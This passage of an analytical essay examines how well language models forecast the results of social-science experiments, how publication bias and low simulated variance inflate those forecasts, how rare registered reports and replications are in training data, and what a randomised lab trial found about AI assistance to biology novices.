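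Each model received the protocol, the questions and instructions to give an average forecast with a range of uncertainty, and had no web access. Vivalt squared each forecast's error, averaged the squared errors within each paper and gave every paper equal weight. The table shows the results for the 21 papers and the date each developer gives for the end of its model's training data or knowledge.

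| Forecaster | Cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.035 |
| Always zero | | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error was 39% lower than the error from using the other papers' average as the forecast. Half of its forecasts were within about 0.05 SD of the result, but the average miss was 0.10 SD, so a minority of large misses accounted for much of the error.

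Some of this error comes from sampling noise in the experiments, which makes reported results differ from the true effects. Vivalt corrects for this where she can by subtracting the squared standard error of each result. On the questions that allow this correction, Astra's error falls from 0.024 to 0.015, so sampling noise accounts for nearly 40% of the apparent forecasting error.

The other papers' average is an easy benchmark to beat, since it predicts the effect of an HIV programme from experiments on tutoring and property taxes. A meta-analysis of similar programmes should do better. Vivalt had earlier collected 635 evaluations of development programmes, and she used them to test how well a meta-analysis predicts a study left out of it. After she rescaled the old effects to the size of the new ones, the meta-analyses had an error of 0.035. Astra's error of 0.021 is lower, but the difference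 is not significant (p = 0.12), and the two figures come from different sets of studies. Vivalt had no human forecasts for the new experiments.

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly well calibrated. Each model gave ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time for five of the six models, but only 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Errors were generally larger where the ranges were wider. The calibration was better than Claude Sonnet 5's on clinical trials, although the two tests used different models and prompts.

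### How inflated the forecasts are

Vivalt fitted a straight line to the forecasts and results from the 21 papers. The slope was 0.86 for Astra and Opus 4.8, and 0.90 for Fable 5. She doesn't state whether the line predicts results from forecasts or the reverse, which affects how to interpret the slope.

If the regression predicts results from forecasts, a slope of 0.86 means that when a forecast is 0.50 SD higher, the expected result is 0.43 SD higher, so the forecasts are slightly too large. She probably ran it this way, because she presents the slopes alongside a chart of the average result for questions grouped by forecast.

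If the line predicts forecasts from results, 0.86 is the wrong correction. A rough calculation from Vivalt's published errors, assuming that the line passes through zero and weighting each question equally, gives a multiplier of about 0.64 for Astra's forecasts, which would remove over a quarter of the squared error. If the line instead predicts results from forecasts, which is more likely, multiplying by 0.86 would remove only about 2%.

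The slopes describe a narrow set of experiments because they give each question equal weight and two papers supply 594 of the 862. One studied newspaper subscriptions in Brazil, and the other tested whether nursing homes treat applicants differently by race. Both papers' plans included findings from a pilot, a small trial run of the experiment. The nursing home plan gave racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points in three responses, so a model could forecast well there by staying close to the pilot.

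Without the papers that supplied pilot findings, Astra's error is 0.023, compared with 0.038 for the other papers' average. Astra's advantage therefore doesn't depend on pilots. However, Vivalt gives no slopes for the reduced sample, so it is unclear how much Astra would inflate an effect that nobody had piloted.

### Changing the prompt or the protocol

Vivalt also asked the models, in one prompt, to consider the relevant literature using a structured reference class (a set of comparable past studies used as a starting point) and, in another, to consider a mixture of scenarios. Neither prompt reduced errors consistently across the models.

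The reference class prompt is the closest of these forecasting prompts to the proposed remedy, since it directs the model to particular evidence before it answers. It might have failed because the models already drew on similar studies without being told to, or because what they recalled of those studies was inflated. But the prompt didn't name a less filtered genre, such as replications or Registered Reports, or ask the model to write in one. The result makes it less likely that changing the instructions will improve forecasts much, though a genre prompt might still help.

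Astra's forecasts also changed by only 0.01 SD on average when Vivalt repeated the original prompt. The earlier advice to sample many continuations applies when each continuation imitates a single study. Vivalt asked for the average directly, which appears to make extra samples mostly unnecessary.

Vivalt found that longer protocols were associated with better forecasts after controlling for registry and document type, although the pattern varied between models and sources. This fits the earlier point that details narrow the range of likely true effects.

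But the studies with long protocols may differ in other ways. A well-funded team may write a longer plan and also recruit more people, which makes its results less noisy and easier to forecast. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a model the same protocol cut to different lengths. If the model's errors grew as the text got shorter, the details themselves would explain the better forecasts.

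### Which results get scored

Vivalt could score a forecast only if the researchers finished the experiment, wrote a paper and reported the relevant number. Journals had mostly not selected which results appeared, because 33 of the 36 papers were working papers or research reports, but researchers could still leave disappointing results unwritten.

Selection can also happen within a paper. Only 38% of the original questions matched a reported result. Many of the others probably failed to match because Claude wrote hundreds of questions about subgroups and time periods that no paper would report in full. But if authors also left out weak results, the reported results would be too large on average, and a model that had learned to predict inflated results would look well calibrated.

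The matched comparison in psychology showed that preregistration doesn't settle this. A stronger test would compare forecasts with results for every registered experiment, including those that never became papers.

### Whether the models had seen the answers

A model could also score well by remembering results. Vivalt searched seminar abstracts, slides, CVs and news reports for earlier disclosures of results, and excluded any paper with one. She also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the 39 papers but some for papers she had excluded, so asking could detect at least some leaks.

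Her strictest check removed each model's best-forecast papers one by one, until up to about half of the sample was gone. The models still beat the other papers' average on what remained, even though this procedure also removes successes that didn't come from memory. Opus 4.6, an older model, did almost as well as Astra on papers released at least eight months after its training data ended, so memory is unlikely to explain most of the accuracy.

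Results can also leak through late changes to the plans. The plan for one experiment on AI tutoring dates from May 2026, two years after its first registration, and contained tables of how much pupils had used the software. Vivalt removed those tables before asking for forecasts. She also repeated the analysis without any paper that had needed such cuts, included pilot findings or contained made-up example results. On the remaining 16 papers, Astra's error was 0.025, compared with 0.042 for the other papers' average. A researcher who knew the results could still have reworded a plan in ways that no search would catch.

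### Simulating the participants

Researchers can ask a model to answer as each participant would, instead of asking it for an effect. A team led by the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar did this with GPT-4 in a 2026 *Nature* study. It covered 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

The method has three steps:

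1. The prompt describes an imaginary person, including age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and worldview.
2. It gives that person the text used in one condition of the experiment, followed by the survey question, and the model answers in character.
3. The researchers average the answers in each condition and subtract one average from the other.

The simulated effects correlated strongly with the real ones. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study with slightly different data, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85, and 0.90 for unpublished experiments that GPT-4 could not have read about. Pooled human forecasts were about as accurate. The correlations were lower for a second set of studies (15 very large ones, with 606 effects), but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

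The predicted effect sizes were much less accurate. GPT-4 estimated effects at around twice their real size, according to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology. *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, an article on the study in the German newspaper taz, reports that human forecasts were inflated too. Bickley also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

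### Why simulated effects are too large

Publication bias could explain this inflation. GPT-4 was trained on many articles on persuasion and framing whose published effects are too large, and its simulated people may react as strongly as the people in those articles. But this influence would be indirect, because the prompt doesn't ask for an effect size or a scientific text, and the model could draw on ordinary conversations and opinion polls, which nobody filtered for statistical significance.

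The other likely cause is that simulated people are too alike. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, ran studies from Many Labs 2, a large replication project in psychology, on GPT-3.5. For some questions, nearly all the simulated participants gave the same answer. Such low variation can inflate a standardised effect without changing the difference between groups. Suppose a message moves the average answer by 0.2 points. If real answers have a standard deviation of 1, then d = 0.2. If simulated answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, the same 0.2 points gives d = 0.8.

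In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) ran 14 of the Many Labs 2 studies on four models, with 1,000 simulated responses for each setup. They varied the models' temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At the two lowest temperatures, 12 effect sizes were above 4, and one reached 21.6. No effect size in Many Labs 2 was above 2, including those from the original studies. Raising the temperature usually made the effects smaller.

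This explains inflation only where researchers divide by the simulated standard deviation, since it wouldn't affect a plain difference between averages. But that difference can also grow if simulated people react too similarly. Suppose a message moves 40% of real people by half a point and doesn't move the rest, perhaps because they skimmed it. The average moves by 0.2 points. If every simulated person reads carefully and moves by half a point, the simulated average moves by 0.5 points.

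Human forecasters also overestimate effects, so a forecast can be too high without any simulated participants. This doesn't prove that publication bias is responsible, since forecasters may also imagine an attentive reader and forget the participants who skimmed. Vivalt's direct forecasts appear to be much less inflated than GPT-4's simulations, which suggests that the simulation method contributes to the inflation. But she used newer models on different experiments, some with pilot results.

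A cleaner comparison would use one model for both direct forecasts and simulations of the same experiments. Researchers could also check whether effects are most inflated on topics with the strongest publication bias. There is direct evidence that low variation can inflate standardised effects, but the role of publication bias in the simulations is still a plausible guess.

A model answering a survey as a 45-year-old Republican isn't writing a journal article, so a prompt can't replace one scientific genre with another. If the simulated people are too alike, telling the model about Registered Reports won't make them more varied.

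### Spotting findings that don't replicate

Saynova and colleagues mainly aimed to identify unreliable findings. If publication bias dominated the simulations, the models should have reproduced famous findings whether or not they were real. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated in people and five had not. A simulation counted as predicting replication if it produced a significant effect in the original direction.

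The models rarely reproduced a finding that had failed in people, and in most runs of the three open models, they never did. But they also missed many findings that had succeeded, and Saynova and colleagues counted a simulation with no variation as a failure. The low rate of false positives may therefore partly reflect how few positive results the models produced overall.

Among runs that kept most of the studies, the best result came from Mistral 7B, a small open model, which gave usable answers for 11. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its predicted replications that were correct with the share of actual replications it identified, was 0.77. Predicting that every study would replicate would have scored 0.78. The model did a little better on accuracy, with eight of 11 correct against seven for the constant prediction. One extra correct answer is no basis for trusting the method,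 particularly since Many Labs 2 appeared in 2018 and its results may have been in the models' training data.

Newer results are more encouraging but still modest. DIW Berlin's *Study on the Replicability of Social Science Research* (2026) reports that AI models and human experts could both partly predict which findings would replicate in SCORE, the project that repeated studies from 164 papers.

### Correcting inflation with a fitted slope

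Inflated forecasts can be corrected with arithmetic, whatever caused the inflation. Let f be a forecast and y the result. Using experiments that have already finished, calculate

b = Σ(f × y) / Σf²

This is the slope of the best line through zero for predicting results from forecasts. Then multiply each new forecast by b.

In an invented example, a model forecast effects of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 in three past experiments, and the results were 0.07, 0.09 and 0.20. Regressing the results on the forecasts, with the line through the origin, gives a slope of 0.105 / 0.21 = 0.50. The table applies this slope to four new experiments.

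| New experiment | Forecast | Forecast × 0.50 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The mean squared error falls from 0.021 to 0.003, although the prompt and the model's ranking of the treatments by effectiveness stay the same. Forecasting zero for all four experiments would have given an error of 0.020, slightly lower than that of the original forecasts.

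In general, when the slope is 0.50, the uncorrected forecasts have exactly the same squared error as forecasts of zero on the experiments used to fit the slope. If GPT-4's twofold inflation means a slope of 0.50, its simulations had no lower squared error than forecasts of no effect, despite their high correlation with the results. With a correlation of 0.85 and an average effect near zero, halving every forecast would remove about 72% of the squared error, although this is calculated from rounded figures.

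The multiplier has to come from the same model, the same kind of prompt and similar experiments. If Astra's slope is 0.86, halving its forecasts would raise the question-weighted squared error from 0.016 to about 0.018.

Rescaling forecasts by a fitted slope also doesn't separate real effects from false ones. In experiment B the treatment did almost nothing, yet the corrected forecast is still 0.10, higher than the forecast for A, where the treatment worked. To improve on rescaling, a genre prompt would have to separate the two. Researchers can test this by fitting one slope to the forecasts from an ordinary prompt and another to those from the genre prompt, then comparing the errors on new experiments. If the genre prompt's advantage disappears once both sets are rescaled, the prompt was only shrinking the forecasts.

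## How much text these genres contain and what it covers

Most of these genres contain few results, mostly from a handful of fields. This limits genre prompts, which depend on the model having been trained on many results in the genre, on questions like the one asked. A fitted slope, by contrast, can correct forecasts using results from a modest number of finished experiments.

### Counting the documents

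No complete list of Registered Reports exists. In *Making Registered Reports Discoverable*, Krenzer, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) describe them as hard to find systematically. They are building a database but expect its first public version to be incomplete. In *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018) report that 91 journals had adopted the format by early 2018 and had published 91 final reports between them. In *Registered report adoption in academic journals*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2024) counted 278 journals by July 2023, and *Practical routes to preregistration* puts the number above 300.

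Many journals that offer registered reports have never published one, so the number of journals is a poor guide to the number of articles. *Supporting open science practices at multidisciplinary scale* (Soper, Cadwallader and Hrynaszkiewicz, 2026) reports that *PLOS One*, a very large journal open to all fields, has offered the format since 2020 and has published 62 registered report articles. *Nature* has only recently published its first completed one, a study of social media algorithms during the 2024 US election, according to Research Information's *Nature expands Registered Reports to all research disciplines*. If 300 journals have published an average of seven each, the total is about 2,000, but this is a guess that could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

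Replications are easier to count. The Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training (FORRT), a network of researchers and volunteers, keeps a library called FLoRA that links original studies to later attempts to repeat them. In August 2026, FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas* listed 4,406 original findings. FLoRA also tracks reproductions, which reanalyse the original data, and 1,975 of the findings had no replication on record. The other 2,431 had a replication: 979 successes, 770 failures, 586 mixed outcomes and 96 with no outcome recorded.

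FLoRA records whether a replication succeeded, but FORRT leaves out the statistics so that the library can grow faster. Effect sizes are in the older FORRT Replication Database. Röseler, Wallrich and Azevedo (2026) say in *Keeping track of replications and reproductions with the FORRT Replication Database* that the database holds over 1,000 checked replications, and that for more than 95% of psychological research, nobody knows whether it would replicate.

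Trial registries are far larger. ClinicalTrials.gov listed 593,334 studies in July, 79,112 of them with posted results, according to registry statistics cited in MedDeviceGuide (2026).

The table compares these counts with 40 million articles, roughly the size of PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. PubMed leaves out much of economics and engineering, so the ratios are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

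| Kind of document | Number | Indexed articles for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports with results | About 2,000 (a guess) | 20,000 |
| Original findings with a replication on record | 2,431 | 16,500 |
| Replications with effect sizes in FORRT's older database | Over 1,000 | Just under 40,000 |
| ClinicalTrials.gov entries with results | 79,112 | 500 |
| ClinicalTrials.gov entries without results | 514,222 | 80 |

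The table omits bias-corrected meta-analyses because the article's title often mentions only "meta-analysis" and not the correction, as with the nudge data, so counting them would mean opening each article. Cochrane, the best-known publisher of systematic reviews in medicine, has several thousand, or one for every few thousand articles, but a systematic review isn't necessarily corrected for bias.

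### Plans without results

Only 13% of the registry's entries have results. A model can learn from the other 87% what registry entries look like, which conditions researchers study and how many patients they hope to recruit, but not how often treatments work.

Even posted results can be hard to use. Koyun began with 30,119 completed trials with results. Of these, 23,755 had a single numerical primary outcome and gave the number of patients analysed in each group. Dropping groups with fewer than 20 patients left 18,077 trials, and only 7,207 of those had a treatment group that could be paired with a valid comparison. A simple program therefore couldn't extract an effect from about three-quarters of the trials with results. A language model can read messier tables than Koyun's program could, but it can't recover a comparison from a trial that had no comparison group.

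Journals also publish study plans. *PLOS One* has published 2,726 study protocols and 62 registered report articles. Some of the 62 may also be plans, because the journal publishes Registered Reports in two stages and Soper and colleagues don't separate the stages in their count. Peer Community in Registered Reports, which reviews such studies independently of any journal, listed 259 records in late 2024, also a mix of accepted plans and finished studies.

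Plans often state the effect researchers expect or hope for, because they need it to choose a sample size, and a model could wrongly treat this number as evidence. A model trained on six registry plans for every entry with results may learn a good deal about hoped-for effects, which can be far from the effects that studies find, as the laboratory trial described below shows.

### Shares of a training corpus

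Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Dolma, a public training set from the Allen Institute for AI, had about 3 trillion tokens in its first version. To estimate how much of a corpus that size each genre could fill, assume 10,000 tokens for an article or a registry entry with results, and 2,000 for an entry without them. Assume also that the corpus contains every document once, in full. For Registered Reports the calculation is

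2,000 × 10,000 / 3,000,000,000,000 = 0.0007%

| Kind of document | Tokens | Share of 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Registered Reports | 20 million | 0.0007% |
| Replications (one report per finding) | 24 million | 0.0008% |
| Registry entries with results | 790 million | 0.026% |
| Registry entries without results | 1.03 billion | 0.034% |

Together, these genres make up about 0.06% of a training corpus, and more than half of that text is study plans. The real shares could be lower, because many articles are behind paywalls and developers' filters may remove pages made mostly of tables. They could also be higher, because popular articles appear on several websites.

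None of this is known for closed models, because their developers don't publish lists of training documents. Outsiders can't tell whether a company licensed journals, copied the whole registry or trained the model on its scientific text several times. Repeating every Registered Report ten times in the training data would raise the genre's share to only 0.007% and would add no new results.

The remedy may still work even though these genres make up a small share of the text, because most of the 3 trillion tokens are web pages unrelated to the effects of drugs or nudges. Its success on any one question depends on how the filtered and unfiltered accounts of that question compare. For ego depletion, there are three multi-laboratory projects and more than 600 other experiments, but the three projects are famous and other papers discuss them at length. Most questions have no comparable projects.

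### What rarity does to a prompt

Rarity also makes the genre harder to reach. If one article in 20,000 is a Registered Report, a predictor that knows only that it is continuing a research article should start at odds of 20,000 to 1 against. Each cue in the prompt multiplies the odds by

(share of Registered Reports with the cue) / (share of other articles with the cue)

A prompt could say that the study was preregistered. Every Registered Report could be described this way, but Soper and colleagues put the preregistration rate at *PLOS One* at 6.1%. If other journals were similar, this cue would multiply the odds that the text is a Registered Report by about 16, leaving them at roughly 1,200 to 1 against. The model would almost certainly continue with an ordinary preregistered study. In the matched comparison in psychology, such studies had positive results as often as unregistered ones.

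A statement that the journal accepted the protocol before data collection is much stronger evidence that an article is a Registered Report. If 80% of Registered Reports contain such a statement, against one in 100,000 other articles (both figures are invented), finding one multiplies the odds by 80,000, to 4 to 1 in favour.

Authors and publishers use the name "Registered Report" loosely, as O'Mahony found with the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR), so it is a weaker signal than it ought to be. The journal's publisher has a collection called *Registered Report* that requires only a published protocol and held 672 articles in 2025. If there are 2,000 genuine Registered Reports and none of them is in that collection, about a quarter of the articles under the label come from JMIR. *Towards an OSF-based Registered Report Template for Software Engineering Controlled Experiments* (2026)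 goes further and treats preregistration and Registered Reports as the same thing. A model trained on such definitions may blend the two.

### Fields, countries and periods

The replications in FLoRA mostly concern psychology and economics. In the *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, *Psychological Science* has 224 original findings, the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* 142 and the *American Economic Review* 108. *The Lancet* has 5, the *New England Journal of Medicine* 4, *JAMA* 3 and the *Journal of Virology* 5. Engineering has almost nothing beyond two computing journals with 4 findings each, and no history journal has the three findings needed to appear on the list.

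Part of this pattern comes from how the library grew. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* warns that coverage reflects where contributors have focused so far, and that the library misses replications not labeled as replications. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, in *Did you know this study was replicated?*, mention another 1,000 pairs of studies awaiting validation. But FLoRA already accepts work from any field, including the humanities, and a bigger search is unlikely to find hundreds of replications in history, where claims are usually about events that happened once.

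Registered Reports began in psychology and remain concentrated there. A search for randomised clinical trials published in the format found only 93. In software engineering, researchers were still proposing a template for the format in 2026. *Nature* now accepts Registered Reports from all disciplines, which may eventually bring the format to more fields, but the announcement itself adds no reports for a model to learn from.

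Trial registries cover medicine and little else. Trials of medical devices are about as close as ClinicalTrials.gov comes to engineering. According to MedDeviceGuide, 11,329 of these trials have results, which is 14% of all entries with results. No registry covers questions such as whether a bridge inspection method prevents collapses.

The registry also leans towards the United States, which has about 4% of the world's people. *Trends, Charts, and Maps* (2019), a ClinicalTrials.gov page, breaks down the 293,889 studies then registered by location: 35% were only in the US, 5% in the US and elsewhere, and 48% only in other countries, while 12% gave no location. The US share is probably this high because registration on the site is mandatory for US trials and for trials of treatments seeking FDA approval but voluntary for others (Our World in Data, *Number of clinical trials with results posted*,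 2025). A model prompted for a registry entry on a treatment used mainly in India or Nigeria will have few local trials to imitate, and response to placebo or the quality of usual care may differ a lot between countries.

All these genres are also young. The registry has doubled since that 2019 count. FORRT dates 93% of the original findings in FLoRA to 2000 or later and under 4% to before 1990. Older claims that nobody has retested, including some still in textbooks, are mostly absent.

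The type of question matters as much as the field. Trials and replications suit effects that researchers can produce on demand within weeks or months, with outcomes common enough to count. Researchers can't randomly assign countries to have a nuclear accident. For a rare catastrophe like this, the genres can cover at most some of the steps that might lead to it. A user who asks for a Registered Report on the catastrophe itself will get a document with no real counterpart.

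### Results that appear only a few times

A model can't always recall a result that appears in its training corpus. Models recall a fact more reliably when many documents repeat it, especially in varied wording. The number of repetitions needed depends on the model and the fact, and larger models generally need fewer. A registry entry that nobody has written about may appear only once, with its main result given as one number among dozens in a table.

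How often the literature repeats a finding depends on citations, and FORRT finds no apparent link between the outcome of a replication and how often researchers cite the original afterwards. Original studies keep gaining citations even after failed replications. Replicators don't pick their targets at random, so FORRT treats the pattern as descriptive. Still, it suggests that models read many repetitions of claims that failed to replicate. If 300 later papers mention a finding and 30 of them also mention that it failed to replicate, a model trained on all 300 sees nine passages that repeat the claim without the correction for each one that includes it.

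A replication prompt could in principle lead the model to draw more on those 30 papers. But if the model never learned the result, it may instead give an effect size typical of replications in general, which would look the same as a recalled one. One check is to ask the model, without web access, for the results of several replications on neighbouring topics and compare its answers with FORRT's database. If it can't recall those, its estimate for an obscure question is probably the average for replications.

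### A risk question with one large trial

There is little evidence yet on whether language models help beginners do laboratory biology. The question matters because a model might help someone without training make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of this question in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

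They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned each to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The core sequence of tasks was growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind widely used in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

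Four of the 77 people with models completed the sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. The table shows these results alongside what people had expected.

| Completed the core sequence | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events. The planners and the forecasters both expected models to more than double the success rate. A language model that had read only the plan would have learned the 40.4% figure.

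There were only nine successes in total, too few to show whether models helped. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Other measures leaned towards a benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded against 55.3% of the others (p = 0.059), and did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step in the group with models. An analysis they added after seeing the data combined all the tasks and estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

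A genre prompt has little else to draw on. Hong and colleagues describe earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work as rare, and either short or limited to at most ten people. Most public studies with human participants tested planning on paper or looking things up. A model asked for a bias-corrected meta-analysis would have one large trial and a few pilots to pool, or only the pilots if its knowledge cutoff falls before February 2026.

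With so little data, the answer depends heavily on what the model assumes beforehand. The trial's interval implies a standard error of about 0.61 on a logarithmic scale. Give the prior assumption a standard deviation of 0.5 on that scale, and the combined estimate is

(prior / 0.5² + trial / 0.61²) / (1 / 0.5² + 1 / 0.61²)

where "prior" and "trial" are the logarithms of the two ratios. Starting from the forecasters' ratio of 2.25, the trial pulls the estimate down to about 1.5. Starting from a ratio of 1, as a reader of many null results might, it ends at about 0.9. (With so few successes the logarithmic approximation is rough.) A prompt for a Registered Report would mostly push the model from the first starting point towards the second. That would look like a correction for publication bias, yet it would come from studies of priming and persuasion that have no bearing on cell culture. For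 a question about danger, an estimate that is too low is also the costlier mistake.

Publication bias on this question may favour reassuring results instead of the usual exciting ones. An advisory board weighed the risks of publishing Hong and colleagues' results before authorising publication, which is sensible for research of this kind. But if such boards were more willing to release reassuring results than detailed evidence that models help, the published record would understate the effect. Two funders each had a representative on the board, and one of them, the Frontier Model Forum, is an industry body whose members include all three companies whose models were tested. Nothing suggests that this changed the outcome here, since the team registered the trial in advance and the funders had no authority over its design. If the published record does favour reassuring results, though, a prompt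 designed to counter a preference for exciting ones would make that bias worse.

Another problem is that even a faithful summary of the careful genres would describe models that few people still use. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial got access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so they had the newest models for only part of it. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. Developers have since replaced all of these models. The paper came out six months after the last session, and a Registered Report on the same question would probably take even longer because it goes through an extra round of review.
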